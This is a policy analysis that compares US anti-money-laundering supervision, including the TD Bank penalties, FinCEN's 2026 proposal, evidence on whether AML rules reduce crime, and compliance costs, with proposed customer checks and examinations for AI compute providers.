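The agencies credited some payments against others, so the bank owed about $3.1 billion in all, more than its 2023 profit of $2.3 billion. It also received five years of probation and two outside monitors, one for three years and one for four. FinCEN ordered a review of past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. The OCC (2024) restricted the bank's growth, which may be a stronger incentive than the fines because the restriction lasts until the bank fixes its program.

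These sums are far larger than the $500,000 fine in the Boston case, partly because penalties now accumulate with each violation. FinCEN could impose up to $69,733 for each day without an adequate program, or about $305 million over twelve years. Each willful failure to file a report is also a separate violation, with an additional penalty of up to $278,937. FinCEN said TD Bank willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

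### The complaint about paperwork

Bankers complain that examiners reward paperwork. An examiner can easily show that a file lacks a memo but rarely that the bank overlooked a launderer, so a cautious bank writes more memos. Treasury Secretary Bessent agreed when FinCEN proposed changes in April 2026, saying that Washington had asked institutions to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

TD Bank's case supports this complaint only in part. The bank's yearly assessments wrongly recorded that its software covered Automated Clearing House payments, and nobody tested the claim. A regulator who accepted such documents would have learned little. But the bank's main problem was spending too little on staff and software, which lighter duties would not have fixed.

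Under FinCEN's proposal, a bank establishes a program by designing it properly for its risks, and maintains it by carrying it out and keeping it up to date. If checks were a serious risk for a bank and it never designed a way to monitor them, it would have failed to establish a proper program. If it designed a way but a data fault kept checks out of the monitoring software, it would have failed to maintain the program. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives data problems that materially weaken a bank's defenses as one example of a failure to maintain.

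The proposal would raise the bar for major action to a "significant or systemic failure", but only for banks that had properly established their programs. Bank regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking major action. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026) points out that they wouldn't have to notify FinCEN when they decided against it, and that examiners could still make informal comments. FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from replacing a bank's reasonable judgment with their own.

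Supervision could become weaker if examiners must show that a failure is systemic before they can act formally. At TD Bank, internal auditors found in 2018 that the bank's software was not monitoring some high-risk countries. An examiner who saw only that finding might have called it an isolated fault, because the full extent of the gap became clear only five years later, when the bank compared its old and new software. Until a failure is shown to be systemic, examiners may have to rely on informal comments, which a bank may ignore, as TD Bank ignored many warnings from its own staff.

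Defenders can reply that the standard is not new. *Old Wine, New Bottles* (Subject to Inquiry, 2026) quotes FinCEN's director as saying in 2014 that the agency would act on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". TD Bank's failures would clearly have met that standard once someone discovered them. But an agency can depart more easily from a policy it follows by choice than from a regulation, and a bank's lawyers could cite a regulation against an examiner who acted early.

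The effect of consultation is harder to predict. FinCEN concluded two anti-money-laundering enforcement actions in 2025, while other authorities concluded about 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. Mondaq expects FinCEN might add its own penalties to more of the other authorities' cases once it hears about them earlier. Consultation might also slow those cases down, since FinCEN has lost staff. K2 Integrity thinks the results will depend as much on how supervisors apply the rule as on its text.

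Comments on FinCEN's proposed rule closed on June 9, 2026. On September 10, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on how to prepare before the final rule was issued. FinCEN does not appear to have issued it by the end of November. Some examinations have become lighter anyway. Since February 2026, examiners at community banks have been able to choose whether to test any transactions or rely on higher-level reviews, according to PCBB (2026).

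### What would work for compute

The most useful power to borrow is standing access, which lets examiners visit a company and read its files without first suspecting a violation. A compute provider with weak checks may never learn that a customer lied, so it would have nothing to report. The dormant 2024 cloud proposal would have come close to this by letting Commerce assess providers' compliance. The November 2026 chip rule relies instead on sellers to ask data centers about their checks.

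Examiners would need contracts, ownership papers, invoices and login records, but not a customer's code or training data. Access would be harder abroad because American officials can't inspect a data center in Malaysia, for example, on their own authority. But the US could make inspections a condition of licenses for new chips.

Sampling needs to change because large compute customers are so few. In the earlier example of a provider with 200 large customers, two of them bad, a random sample of 20 files would miss both about 81 percent of the time. Examiners should read all 200 files, which would take four people ten weeks if each read one file a day. They could keep sampling small accounts, where they only need to know whether the checks generally work.

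The lesson from TD Bank is that examiners should also look for customers who have no file. A data center with 50,000 chips can supply 108 million chip-hours in ninety days. If the customer files account for 70 million, and maintenance and idle time for another 20 million, somebody may have used the remaining 18 million without being checked. Banks have no equally simple total to compare with their files, so this part of an examination could work better for compute.

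The practice of keeping findings confidential is also worth copying, at least at first. A company is more likely to admit a weakness if the admission won't appear in the news, and publishing a flaw before the provider fixes it would show evaders which provider to use. But secrecy also hides a regulator's failures. The usual compromise is to publish totals, which works for thousands of banks but not for five cloud companies, since readers could guess which company each number referred to. A compute regulator could instead publish each finding after a fixed delay, perhaps two years, with customers' names removed.

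Sanctions should increase in steps. A regulator that can only issue a warning or shut a provider down will mostly issue warnings, because a shutdown would also cut off the hospitals and banks that run on that provider's cloud. The regulator could start with a private deadline, then bar the provider from taking new large customers, and finally limit the number of chips it may add, much as the OCC limited TD Bank's growth. Daily fines would also help. At FinCEN's rate, a provider could be fined about $25 million for a year without an adequate program. That is modest for the largest companies but far more than the $250,000 maximum they might have faced for a missing certification under the 2024 proposal.

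A regulator could require independent testing at little cost, and the tests could be more realistic than a review of files. Testers could set up a shell company with a hidden foreign parent and try to rent a thousand chips. FinCEN's April proposal would generally bar compliance officers and their subordinates from doing the testing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, and a compute rule should do the same. The results should go to the regulator as well as the board, because TD Bank's auditors found serious problems that managers left unfixed for years.

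### Who would do the examining

BIS is the obvious candidate for compute regulator because it already writes the chip rules and can deny a company new chips. But its staff mostly review licenses and investigate violations, and Congress gave it only $191 million for all its work in the 2024 fiscal year. The new Commerce unit that Egan and Heim proposed could hire people who understand both data centers and corporate ownership, though it would need a budget and probably a new law.

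The cost of examinations depends mainly on how many companies the rules cover. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover between 25 and 1,837 providers. Suppose four examiners spend six weeks a year on each provider, and each examiner works 46 weeks a year and costs $250,000, including overhead. Examining 25 providers would take about 13 examiners and $3.3 million a year. Examining all 1,837 would take about 960 examiners and $240 million, more than BIS's 2024 budget. A regulator that started with the largest providers would cover most of the chips for a small fraction of the cost of examining every provider.

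A six-week examination would not be long enough for Amazon or Microsoft. Examiners of the largest banks carry out targeted reviews throughout the examination cycle, each covering one business line or system, and a compute regulator could do the same. A permanent team of ten at each of the five largest providers would cost another $12.5 million under the same assumptions.

Overseeing so few companies would also create problems that bank examiners face to a lesser degree. FinCEN could point out that TD Bank spent far less on compliance than its peers, but a compute regulator would have little basis for comparing five very different cloud companies. Examiners who spend years at one provider may adopt its views, or hope for a job there at several times their salary. Rotating examiners regularly and making them wait before joining a provider would reduce both risks.

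Private auditors could supply expertise that the government lacks, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them, so they may lose the contract if their report is harsh. FinCEN set better terms for TD Bank's monitor. The bank had to propose at least three candidates and pay the one FinCEN chose, and it could not hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterward. A compute regulator with a dozen employees could use auditors on these terms and repeat some of their work to check it.

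### Yearly audits of AI developers

The main alternative to examining compute providers is to have outside auditors inspect AI developers. Illinois's 2026 law requires such audits every year. An auditor could read safety tests, interview researchers and check whether the company follows its own safety plan. A cloud company's files contain almost none of this information. Developer audits can also reach companies that train models in their own data centers.

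Audits are therefore the better tool for overseeing the safety of known frontier developers. Cloud invoices would still be useful for checking what a developer tells its auditor.

Audits are much less useful for export control. A Chinese company that rents chips through a front in Singapore won't volunteer for an Illinois audit, and the front may not count as an AI developer at all. Only the provider deals with that customer, so an examiner would have to look for the front in the provider's files. A yearly audit or examination also comes too late for a customer who rents thousands of chips for three months and leaves, but a provider that expects an examination has a reason to check customers before they start.

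## Whether the bank rules reduce crime

Bank examiners can establish whether a bank follows the rules, but not whether the rules prevent crime. Critics who doubt that the rules work usually point to how little criminal money governments seize or freeze. The best-known estimate comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011). The report's press release, UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011), puts the share at less than 1 percent of the world's illicit money. OCCRP's *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP* puts it at about 0.2 percent. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances.

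### Three billion dollars out of three trillion

Pol divided the roughly $3 billion that authorities intercept each year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). This suggests that authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal funds, but both numbers are unreliable.

Nobody counts criminal income directly, so a researcher estimating what drug dealers earn has to guess how many people use drugs, how much they take and what they pay. The estimate also depends on whether it includes every sale or only sales to users. If an importer sells a kilogram of cocaine for $30,000, a wholesaler resells it for $50,000 and street dealers sell it for $100,000, users have spent $100,000, but the three sales add up to $180,000. Some of the money never needs laundering, because dealers spend it in cash on rent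 and food.

UNODC estimated that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world output. It noted that this was consistent with the International Monetary Fund's range of 2 to 5 percent, though many other estimates would also fit so wide a range. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* dates the range to 1998 and converts it to between $800 billion and $2 trillion for 2025. Those figures imply world output of $40 trillion, but estimates cited by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) imply about $100 trillion, so the range should be $2 trillion to $5 trillion. The lower figures are apparently old ones repeated without adjusting for growth.

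The amount seized is easier to count, but people disagree about what to include. Courts later return some of the money that police freeze, and some seizures, such as cash an officer finds in a truck, have nothing to do with banks. Penalties on banks also complicate the count. TD Bank's penalties in 2024 were about as large as Pol's figure for a year of recoveries worldwide, but most of that sum was punishment for the bank, not money taken from criminals.

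Pol (2018) acknowledged the limits of such figures in an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calling the seizure rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. According to the publisher's summary, some of the data are poorly substantiated.

Authorities almost certainly seize very little of what criminals earn, even if the estimates are far off. If authorities recovered five times as much as Pol estimates, and criminals earned only a third as much, the recovery rate would still be only 1.5 percent. But the estimates are too rough to show whether authorities are getting better at recovering the money.

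### What a seizure rate cannot show

If a rule stopped all drug sales, the authorities would have no drug money to seize, so a low seizure rate could mean that the rule has succeeded completely or failed completely.

Rules can also hurt criminals without seizing their money. If stricter checks raised launderers' fees by one percentage point, criminals laundering $1.6 trillion a year would pay $16 billion more, over five times what Pol says authorities intercept. The fees would go to other criminals, but drug dealing would be less profitable. Bank records can also help convict someone who has already spent the money.

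Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, wrote that, beyond anecdotes, nobody knew how the rules affected laundering methods, prices or people's willingness to commit crimes. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. A Global Anticorruption Blog post, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), summarizes their answer to its title question as "Not really." They did find evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises.

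The negative finding is partly a result of poor measurement. If laundering fell from 4 to 3 percent of world output, criminals would be laundering $1 trillion less each year in a $100 trillion economy, but both percentages would lie inside the IMF's range, so nobody could be sure that laundering had fallen. Poor measurement also weakens the case for the rules, because their supporters have had decades to demonstrate a benefit that large and still can't.

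World totals also combine different outcomes. The rules might reduce crime, push dirty money elsewhere, or help investigators catch more criminals without changing the amount of crime. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to compare people or places that the rules affected strongly with others that they affected less.

### Colombia's drug towns

In 2008, Colombia required its financial institutions to set up systems for identifying and managing the risk of money laundering. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) used this regulation to test whether such rules keep drug money out of banks.

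Nobody records where drug money is, so the researchers used police records of cocaine confiscated in each municipality before the regulation as a proxy. They then compared how bank deposits changed in municipalities with many confiscations and in those with few. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a recession.

After the regulation, deposits grew more slowly in municipalities with more drug activity. In the working-paper version, Slutzky and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more drug activity reduced deposit growth by 1.2 percentage points. That cut the earlier average by 12.4 percent, from roughly 9.7 to 8.5 percent.

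The slowdown did not become noticeable until 18 months after the regulation took effect. At about the same time, the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors more than doubled in a single quarter. As in Boston in 1985, people seem to have responded when the government started enforcing the rules. The study therefore does not show how much of the slowdown came from banks' checks and how much from fear of prosecutors.

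The researchers also found that the policy hurt honest businesses. When deposits in drug areas shrank, banks that relied on them had less to lend in towns with no drug trade than their competitors there. The researchers compared banks within the same municipality, which helped rule out a fall in local demand for loans as the cause. They then matched loans to the accounts of more than 20,000 firms. Among small firms, one standard deviation more exposure to the affected banks went with a 9.3 percent larger decline in sales and a 24.3 percent larger decline in debt. Satellite images of lights at night also showed less economic activity in exposed municipalities, which suggests that business had not simply moved into the informal economy.

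This is good evidence that bank rules, when enforced, can keep some dirty money out of banks, but not that they reduced drug trafficking. Traffickers could have held more cash, bought land or used banks elsewhere. According to the working paper, eight of Colombia's 32 departments (its main regions) had no coca crops in 2008, but that number later fell to three, and estimated cocaine output rose by 31 percent in 2017 alone. Many other things affect coca growing, so these figures don't prove that the rule failed to reduce trafficking, but any reduction was too small to stop the industry from growing.

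### American counties after 2012

In the United States, enforcement became much stricter at the end of 2012. First Bank of Delaware lost its charter that November, and HSBC paid $1.9 billion over money laundering in December. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties that the White House had designated as High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas with other counties from 2010 to 2016. All banks faced the same national rules, but those in the designated counties had more suspicious activity to deal with.

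In the drug counties, the number of small-bank branches fell by about 3 percent relative to other counties, while large banks expanded and the total number of branches barely changed. Complying with the rules costs small banks more relative to their size. Large banks also lent more, including about 14 percent more small-business loans under a federal program for poorer communities, so total lending in the drug counties did not fall detectably. The number of businesses there grew by about 1 percent relative to other counties, and the median asking price of homes rose by about 5 percent.

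The evidence for the shift from small to large banks is stronger than the evidence that it made the drug counties richer. The typical drug county had about six times the population of the other counties, and larger counties may have recovered differently from the financial crisis. Ağca and colleagues got broadly similar results for branches when they repeated the analysis using matched and neighboring counties. They controlled for local conditions in the economic comparisons too, but differences in recovery could still explain part of the gains.

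They also examined eight measures of crime reported to the FBI, to check whether a fall in crime could explain the economic gains. Seven showed no detectable change. Burglary fell by about 4.5 percent, but that result met only the loosest of the usual statistical standards, which accepts a one in ten chance of a false positive. If the eight tests were independent, there would be a 57 percent chance of at least one such result by luck.

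The crime test has two other weaknesses. Its estimates are so imprecise that a 5 percent fall in violent crime would also fit the data. It also covers offenses such as robbery, assault and car theft, but not drug dealing or fraud, which are more closely connected to laundering. The study therefore provides no evidence that stricter enforcement reduced crime, but it could easily have missed a modest effect on the crimes that matter most.

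Deposits in the drug counties rose by about 2 percent relative to others, the opposite of what happened in Colombia. Legal money probably makes up so much of the deposits in large American counties that a change in drug money would hardly show, so the rise is weak evidence that American enforcement attracted dirty money.

### Where the money might have gone

Displacement is especially hard to detect because researchers have to guess where to look. In *Dark Banking?*, Aldama-Navarrete found that cartel activity in Mexico increased local bank deposits. After a "law-and-order" government won an election, money flowed into branches of US banks along the border. The finding shows how a country could report less dirty money at home while its neighbor's banks received more, although it concerns a government crackdown rather than a bank rule.

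Ağca and colleagues checked whether launderers had moved from banks to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and bars, which can pass off drug money as sales. After 2012, jobs in these industries fell by about 4 percent in the drug counties, relative to other industries and counties. One would expect jobs to rise if launderers had moved there.

The researchers were less able to rule out laundering through real estate. Launderers could have paid cash for houses, since for most of the period title companies did not have to identify the owners behind such purchases. The researchers think easier credit better explains the higher prices, because prices rose more in poorer neighborhoods and launderers typically buy expensive homes. This is reasonable, but a launderer who wants to avoid attention might buy several cheaper houses instead of one expensive one.

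### What investigators gain

Supporters' most modest claim for the rules, that bank records help catch criminals, is also the best supported. GAO found that most of the relevant federal staff had used BSA reports, and FinCEN's figures on searches also support the claim. Nazzari and Reuter agree that the system helps, and *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, a Maryland Today article about their review, says that bank reports have helped police apprehend drug dealers.

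But a survey of users can't show what would have happened without the reports. An investigator who finds a suspect's account in the database might otherwise have found it a week later with a subpoena. Agents may also search more often in important cases, which they would be more likely to win anyway.

A backlog at the IRS's Detroit data center in 1985 and 1986 kept investigators from seeing recent cash reports. This could have provided a better test. If cases from that period took longer or produced fewer convictions than earlier ones, the difference would roughly measure how much the reports helped.

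More reports don't necessarily mean better investigations. The drug counties that Ağca and colleagues studied accounted for 74 percent of suspicious activity reports in 2012 and about 80 percent in the next two years. The researchers suggest that large banks may have found more laundering, filed more reports to protect themselves, or accepted more criminals as customers. The counts alone don't show which of these happened, although the first would be good news and the last would mean that the policy had backfired.

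### Why decades of data have not settled the question

*Anti-money laundering* points out that since 1990 governments have set no specific, measurable goals for how much anti-money-laundering rules should reduce or prevent crime. Officials have instead counted what was easy to count, such as reports filed and programs adopted.

Comparing countries doesn't show whether the rules reduce crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, grades how well countries meet them. Countries with better compliance tend to have less crime, but as Fracassi and colleagues note, they also tend to be wealthier, so they can better afford complex controls. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the FATF itself found that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal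 activity.

Comparisons within a country are more convincing, but they miss any effect that is the same everywhere. If stricter enforcement reduced crime by 10 percent both in drug counties and everywhere else, the method used in Colombia and the United States would find no effect, because it measures only the difference between the two groups. Lawmakers applied new rules to all banks at once, so researchers had to improvise a comparison group from maps of the drug trade.

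People also disagree about what it would prove if the rules failed to reduce crime. Nazzari and Reuter blame the poor results partly on rich countries that never adopted important parts of the system, on large banks that repeatedly broke the rules, and on weak supervision. A defender could therefore say that the rules haven't really been tried. TD Bank, for example, applied much weaker controls to its customers than the rules required.

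This defense can be tested, because it predicts that crime or laundering will fall where enforcement tightens. The evidence so far is mixed, since dirty deposits seem to have fallen in Colombia but crime did not detectably fall in the American counties. Even if the defense is right, a system that works only when banks and governments behave much better than they have for decades may be poorly designed. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe the current regime as complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective. They find its efficacy hard to measure, but they see meaningful room for improvement and propose principles for fixing it.

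### What a compute scheme should record from the first day

A compute scheme needs a different measure of success for each of its aims. For export control, the obvious measure is how much advanced computing power restricted companies obtain from abroad. For cyber abuse, it could be how quickly investigators identify the person who rented a server used in an attack. Safety oversight is harder to judge, because twenty years without a disaster could mean that the rules worked or that the danger was small. A more practical measure would be the share of large training runs that the government knew about before they finished. Officials could estimate this share from the models above the threshold that developers announce, but the estimate would leave out models that nobody announced.

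Compute regulators have an advantage over bank regulators because the supply of advanced chips is easier to measure than the amount of criminal money, which nobody knows. A few companies design nearly all advanced chips and know how many they have sold, so a regulator could estimate the total chip-hours available in a country and the share used by customers whose owners have been verified. The estimate would miss smuggled chips, but it would still be much better than the guess that criminal money equals between 2 and 5 percent of world output.

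The most urgent task is to record how things were before the rules changed. Data centers that were already supplying restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license under the US rule on remote access. BIS could ask every applicant how many chip-hours each restricted customer used during the previous year. It should also ask operators that drop such customers instead of applying. Many of those records will be gone in five years, and nobody will be able to reconstruct the starting point without them.

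Regulators should also investigate randomly chosen customers to find evaders that ordinary alerts miss. If a regulator picked 300 large compute customers at random from the whole industry, traced their ownership thoroughly and found no hidden restricted company, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all large compute customers were hiding one. This assumes that a thorough search would find any hidden owner, which won't always be true.

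Tracking prices would be another way to test whether the rules on computing power work. Each year, test buyers could try to rent the same number of chips without revealing who owns their company. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 for an ordinary customer and $2.20 from providers that don't ask about ownership. Evading the rules would then add only 10 percent to the price, which would hardly deter a determined buyer. If the price from those providers rose to $4, the rules would be having a real effect even if nobody had been caught. Researchers have no comparable long-term record of the fees that money launderers charge.

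New duties could start at different times for different providers. For example, a regulator could draw lots to decide which half of the providers to inspect in the first year, then compare the two halves. It would have to check whether evaders had moved to uninspected providers, because this can make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose each half starts with 50 hidden restricted customers, and 20 customers move from the inspected half to the other. The inspected providers would then have 30 and the others 70. Inspection would seem to have cut evasion by more than half, but the total would still be 100.

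For every report, the regulator should record whether an official read it, whether the information was new to them, and what they did next. An official could record this in perhaps a minute when closing a case, but reconstructing it for millions of old reports would be nearly impossible.

Lawmakers should also give outside researchers access to these records, with customers' names removed. Banks' suspicious activity reports are confidential, so independent researchers mostly have to work with totals. The agencies that can read the reports have an interest in finding them useful.

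## What the checks cost and who pays

Banks pay for anti-money-laundering checks in salaries, software and audit fees. Published estimates of the total yearly cost range from about $1.5 billion for the United States to $61 billion for the United States and Canada. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different activities and scale up from small samples in different ways.

### From eleven banks to $61 billion

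GAO's 2020 report has the most detailed accounting. It estimated how much 11 banks and credit unions spent in 2018 on staff time, software and outside help for each BSA duty. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. GAO left out fines, sanctions checks and most overhead, and it warned that 11 institutions cannot represent the whole industry. Even for a single bank, the total depends on what is counted. GAO's estimate for one of the largest was about $15 million, which included the time of tellers and branch managers. The bank's compliance department had a budget of about $13 million, which included office space and travel.

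*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby group, covers much bigger institutions. The participating banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on these duties, according to the American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. GAO's summary of the survey gives a median of $600 million a year for banks with at least $500 billion in assets, and $24.8 million for those with $50 billion to $200 billion. The second figure is close to GAO's estimates of $15 million and $21 million for the two largest banks it studied. The institute would like lighter rules and GAO has no such interest, so their rough agreement makes both sets of figures more believable.

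FinCEN's estimates of the time its rules take depend on which tasks it counts. In a 2020 notice on customer identification, which covered 16,938 financial institutions, FinCEN separated the burden it had traditionally counted from a broader measure it proposed adding. Counting more tasks could raise the official total sharply even if no bank spent more.

In a 2016 study that GAO summarizes, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, started with official estimates of the time that 13 requirements take. It valued that time at $62 an hour, which came to $1.5 billion a year. It then added $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion for training and implementation by assuming that 10 to 20 percent of the country's 257,000 compliance officers worked full time on the BSA. The lower figure is roughly 25,700 people × 2,000 hours × $62. So most of Heritage's total depends on a guess about how compliance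 officers spend their time.

The largest totals come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. It put the annual cost at more than $206 billion worldwide (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2023) and $61 billion in the United States and Canada (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2024). These totals cover all financial crime compliance, including sanctions checks, at insurers and asset managers as well as banks.

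Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), the survey behind the $61 billion, multiplied the average spending that respondents reported in each country by the number of financial institutions there. But 62 percent of its 160 respondents worked at institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, and most American institutions are much smaller.

A sample with too many large institutions can inflate the estimated total. In an earlier LexisNexis survey, institutions above $10 billion spent an average of $14.1 million a year, and smaller ones spent $1.2 million. If 62 percent of a sample are large, its average is about $9.2 million, and multiplying by 9,000 institutions gives $83 billion. If only 5 percent of the 9,000 are large, the true average is about $1.8 million and the total is about $17 billion. Forrester's description of its method mentions no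 adjustment for size, so its total may be several times too high.

| Estimate | Who it covers | What it counts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 11 banks and credit unions | Staff time, software and outside firms for BSA duties | $14,000 to $21 million each |
| Bank Policy Institute | Large banks | Compliance staff, technology and outside firms | About $2.4 billion for all participants |
| Heritage Foundation | US financial institutions | Official time estimates, plus assumed training and implementation | $4.7 billion to $7.9 billion |
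| LexisNexis and Forrester | Financial institutions in the US and Canada | All financial crime compliance | $61 billion |

US banks' total spending on BSA duties seems more likely to be several billion dollars than nearly $60 billion, but nobody has measured it well. The FDIC has drafted a survey of compliance costs that could help. In November 2025, the Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House Association supported the survey's aims but objected that it covered only 2024, because spending varies a lot from year to year.

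### Where the money goes

At the 11 banks GAO studied, customer due diligence accounted for an average of 29 percent of direct costs and reporting for 28 percent. Collecting and reviewing a new customer's information cost an average of $15 per account, ranging from $5 to $44. Bank employees needed about half an hour for a personal account and over an hour for a business account.

Suspicious activity reports cost between about $300 and $18,000 each. Monitoring and investigation made up 83 percent of the cost, while completing and filing the reports made up about 7 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Another spent about 80 hours on each of two reports about possible fraud against older customers.

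Raising the reporting thresholds would cut banks' costs by a smaller percentage than it would cut the number of reports. Doubling the $10,000 cash threshold and the $5,000 suspicious activity threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of cash reports and 21 percent of suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. But a cash report cost only about $7, and cash reports accounted for about 3 percent of the average bank's direct costs, so filing 65 percent fewer would save about 2 percent of those costs. Filing fewer SARs might save another 5 percent at most, since a bank often has to investigate an alert before it knows how much money is involved.

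### Why small banks pay proportionately more

The three smallest institutions in GAO's study spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on BSA compliance, compared with about 0.6 percent at the three largest. Some tasks, such as searching records for suspects law enforcement has named, take about the same work at any bank. FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of suspects in 2018. A credit union with seven employees searched by hand for eight hours per list, or 224 hours that year, which made up about a third of its compliance spending. Most of the other institutions used software and needed an hour or less per list.

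Software helps large banks more because they can spread its price over more customers. A credit union with less than $200 million in assets spent $24,000 a year on compliance software, a third of its compliance costs. A bank with at least $1.1 billion in assets spent $53,000, or 12 percent.

An institution's size doesn't fully explain how much it spends on the checks. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports a range of 0.4 to 2.4 percent of operating expenses. Ten of the institutions fell within that range, but one credit union spent 4.9 percent. It served check cashers and similar businesses and filed 17,691 cash reports, while a credit union of about the same size filed 42 and spent 1.1 percent.

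Accounts like GAO's can also miss costs hidden in ordinary work. *The Additional Burden of the Bank Security Act on Community Banks*, by Lewis, Wallace and Thapa, looks for these costs by modeling the expenses of all US community banks. It finds that the PATRIOT Act of 2001 increased the burden, especially for banks in states with casinos. The difference between states makes it less likely that an unrelated national change after 2001 explains the result.

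Customers rarely pay a separate charge for compliance. Of GAO's 11 institutions, only the credit union with the check cashers had one, a monthly fee on those businesses. But some banks set interest rates and fees to cover general overhead, so all their customers pay a little. Many banks also save money by refusing customers who are expensive to check.

### Commerce's $39 and the industry's $4,500

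The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) responded at length to the Commerce Department's cost analysis for its 2024 cloud proposal. The coalition's members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. According to the coalition, Commerce estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that a provider would spend 330 hours a year on its program. The 330 hours seem to come from the 20-minute estimate, since checking 1,000 new accounts, Commerce's upper estimate for one provider, would take 333 hours. If so, the estimate leaves almost no time to design the program, train staff or investigate a customer whose papers look wrong.

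The coalition argued that a check would cost far more. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such checks, in which one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Most banks in the survey did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had 500 to 3,000 employees working on them. A bank with 1,500 employees and 3,000 reviews a month would complete only two reviews per employee each month, so these were probably reviews of complicated corporate customers. GAO's average of $15 is a better guide to the cost of a simple account, and Commerce's $39 is well above it. But 20 minutes is too short for a foreign company with several owners, since banks need over an hour for an ordinary business account.

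The coalition's objection about set-up costs is stronger. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million to build identity checks into its sign-up process. The coalition says Commerce did not include this cost. If the company spread $1 million over five years, it would pay $200,000 a year. That would add $200 to each $39 check if it checked 1,000 accounts a year, $2,000 if it checked 100, and $2 if it checked 100,000.

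The two sides also disagree about how many companies and customers the rule would cover. Commerce's upper estimates are 1,837 providers with 1,000 accounts each, which at $39 per account puts the checks at about $72 million a year. The coalition pointed to a Census category with over 17,000 companies and to nearly 200 million live websites. Neither number measures how many foreign customers open cloud accounts each year, and both rest partly on the broadest possible reading of a vague definition. But Commerce's figure also seems too low, because it leaves out the work of telling foreign customers from American ones.

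Some of the burden would fall outside the compliance department. The coalition warned that resellers might have to share valuable customer lists with their suppliers, and that identity checks would take money away from detecting attacks. It also expected some customers to move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. These effects are plausible, but the coalition did not estimate their size.

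### A $5,000 review

Suppose a thorough review of a compute customer, including its parent companies and beneficial owners, costs $5,000, slightly above the top of the range in the Fenergo survey. The table compares this review with Commerce's $39 check for customers of different sizes.

| Customer's yearly spending | $39 check as a share of spending | $5,000 review as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
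| $500 | 7.8% | 1,000% |
| $25,000 | 0.16% | 20% |
| $1 million | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| $50 million | Less than 0.001% | 0.01% |

If Calder Weather, the forecasting company from the earlier example, spends $50 million, the cost of a $5,000 review is negligible for both Calder and its provider. The same review would cost ten times the $500 a year that Northfield Software pays to rent a server, so the provider would have to turn Northfield away or skip the review.

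If a provider keeps a share *m* of what a customer spends after its other costs, and a review costs *c*, the customer is worth accepting only if it spends more than *c*/*m*. At a 20 percent margin, a customer must spend $25,000 a year to cover a $5,000 review, or $195 to cover the $39 check.

This is a good argument for limiting thorough reviews to large customers, but it doesn't justify a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $139 million. A run of 10²³ operations, the level that President Biden's order set for biological models, costs about $139,000, so a $5,000 review would add 3.6 percent. A company renting 758 H100s for a year, just enough to pass BIS's export threshold, would pay $13.3 million, and the review would add 0.04 percent. Providers could afford to review customers much smaller than those doing the largest training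 runs, though they might have too many of them to examine each one closely.

A threshold based on cost would still miss hackers who rent small servers, and larger customers could stay below it by splitting their spending among several accounts or providers.

### Whether the rules would favor the largest providers

Evidence from banking suggests that strict rules can help large firms take business from small ones. Ağca and colleagues found that when enforcement tightened after 2012 in American counties with heavy drug trafficking, small banks lost branches and large banks expanded. The same could happen among cloud companies. If a small provider with $10 million in yearly revenue spends $200,000 a year on the engineering described above and $300,000 on two compliance employees, it is spending 5 percent of its revenue. A provider with $50 billion in revenue could spend a hundred times as much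 and still be spending only 0.1 percent.

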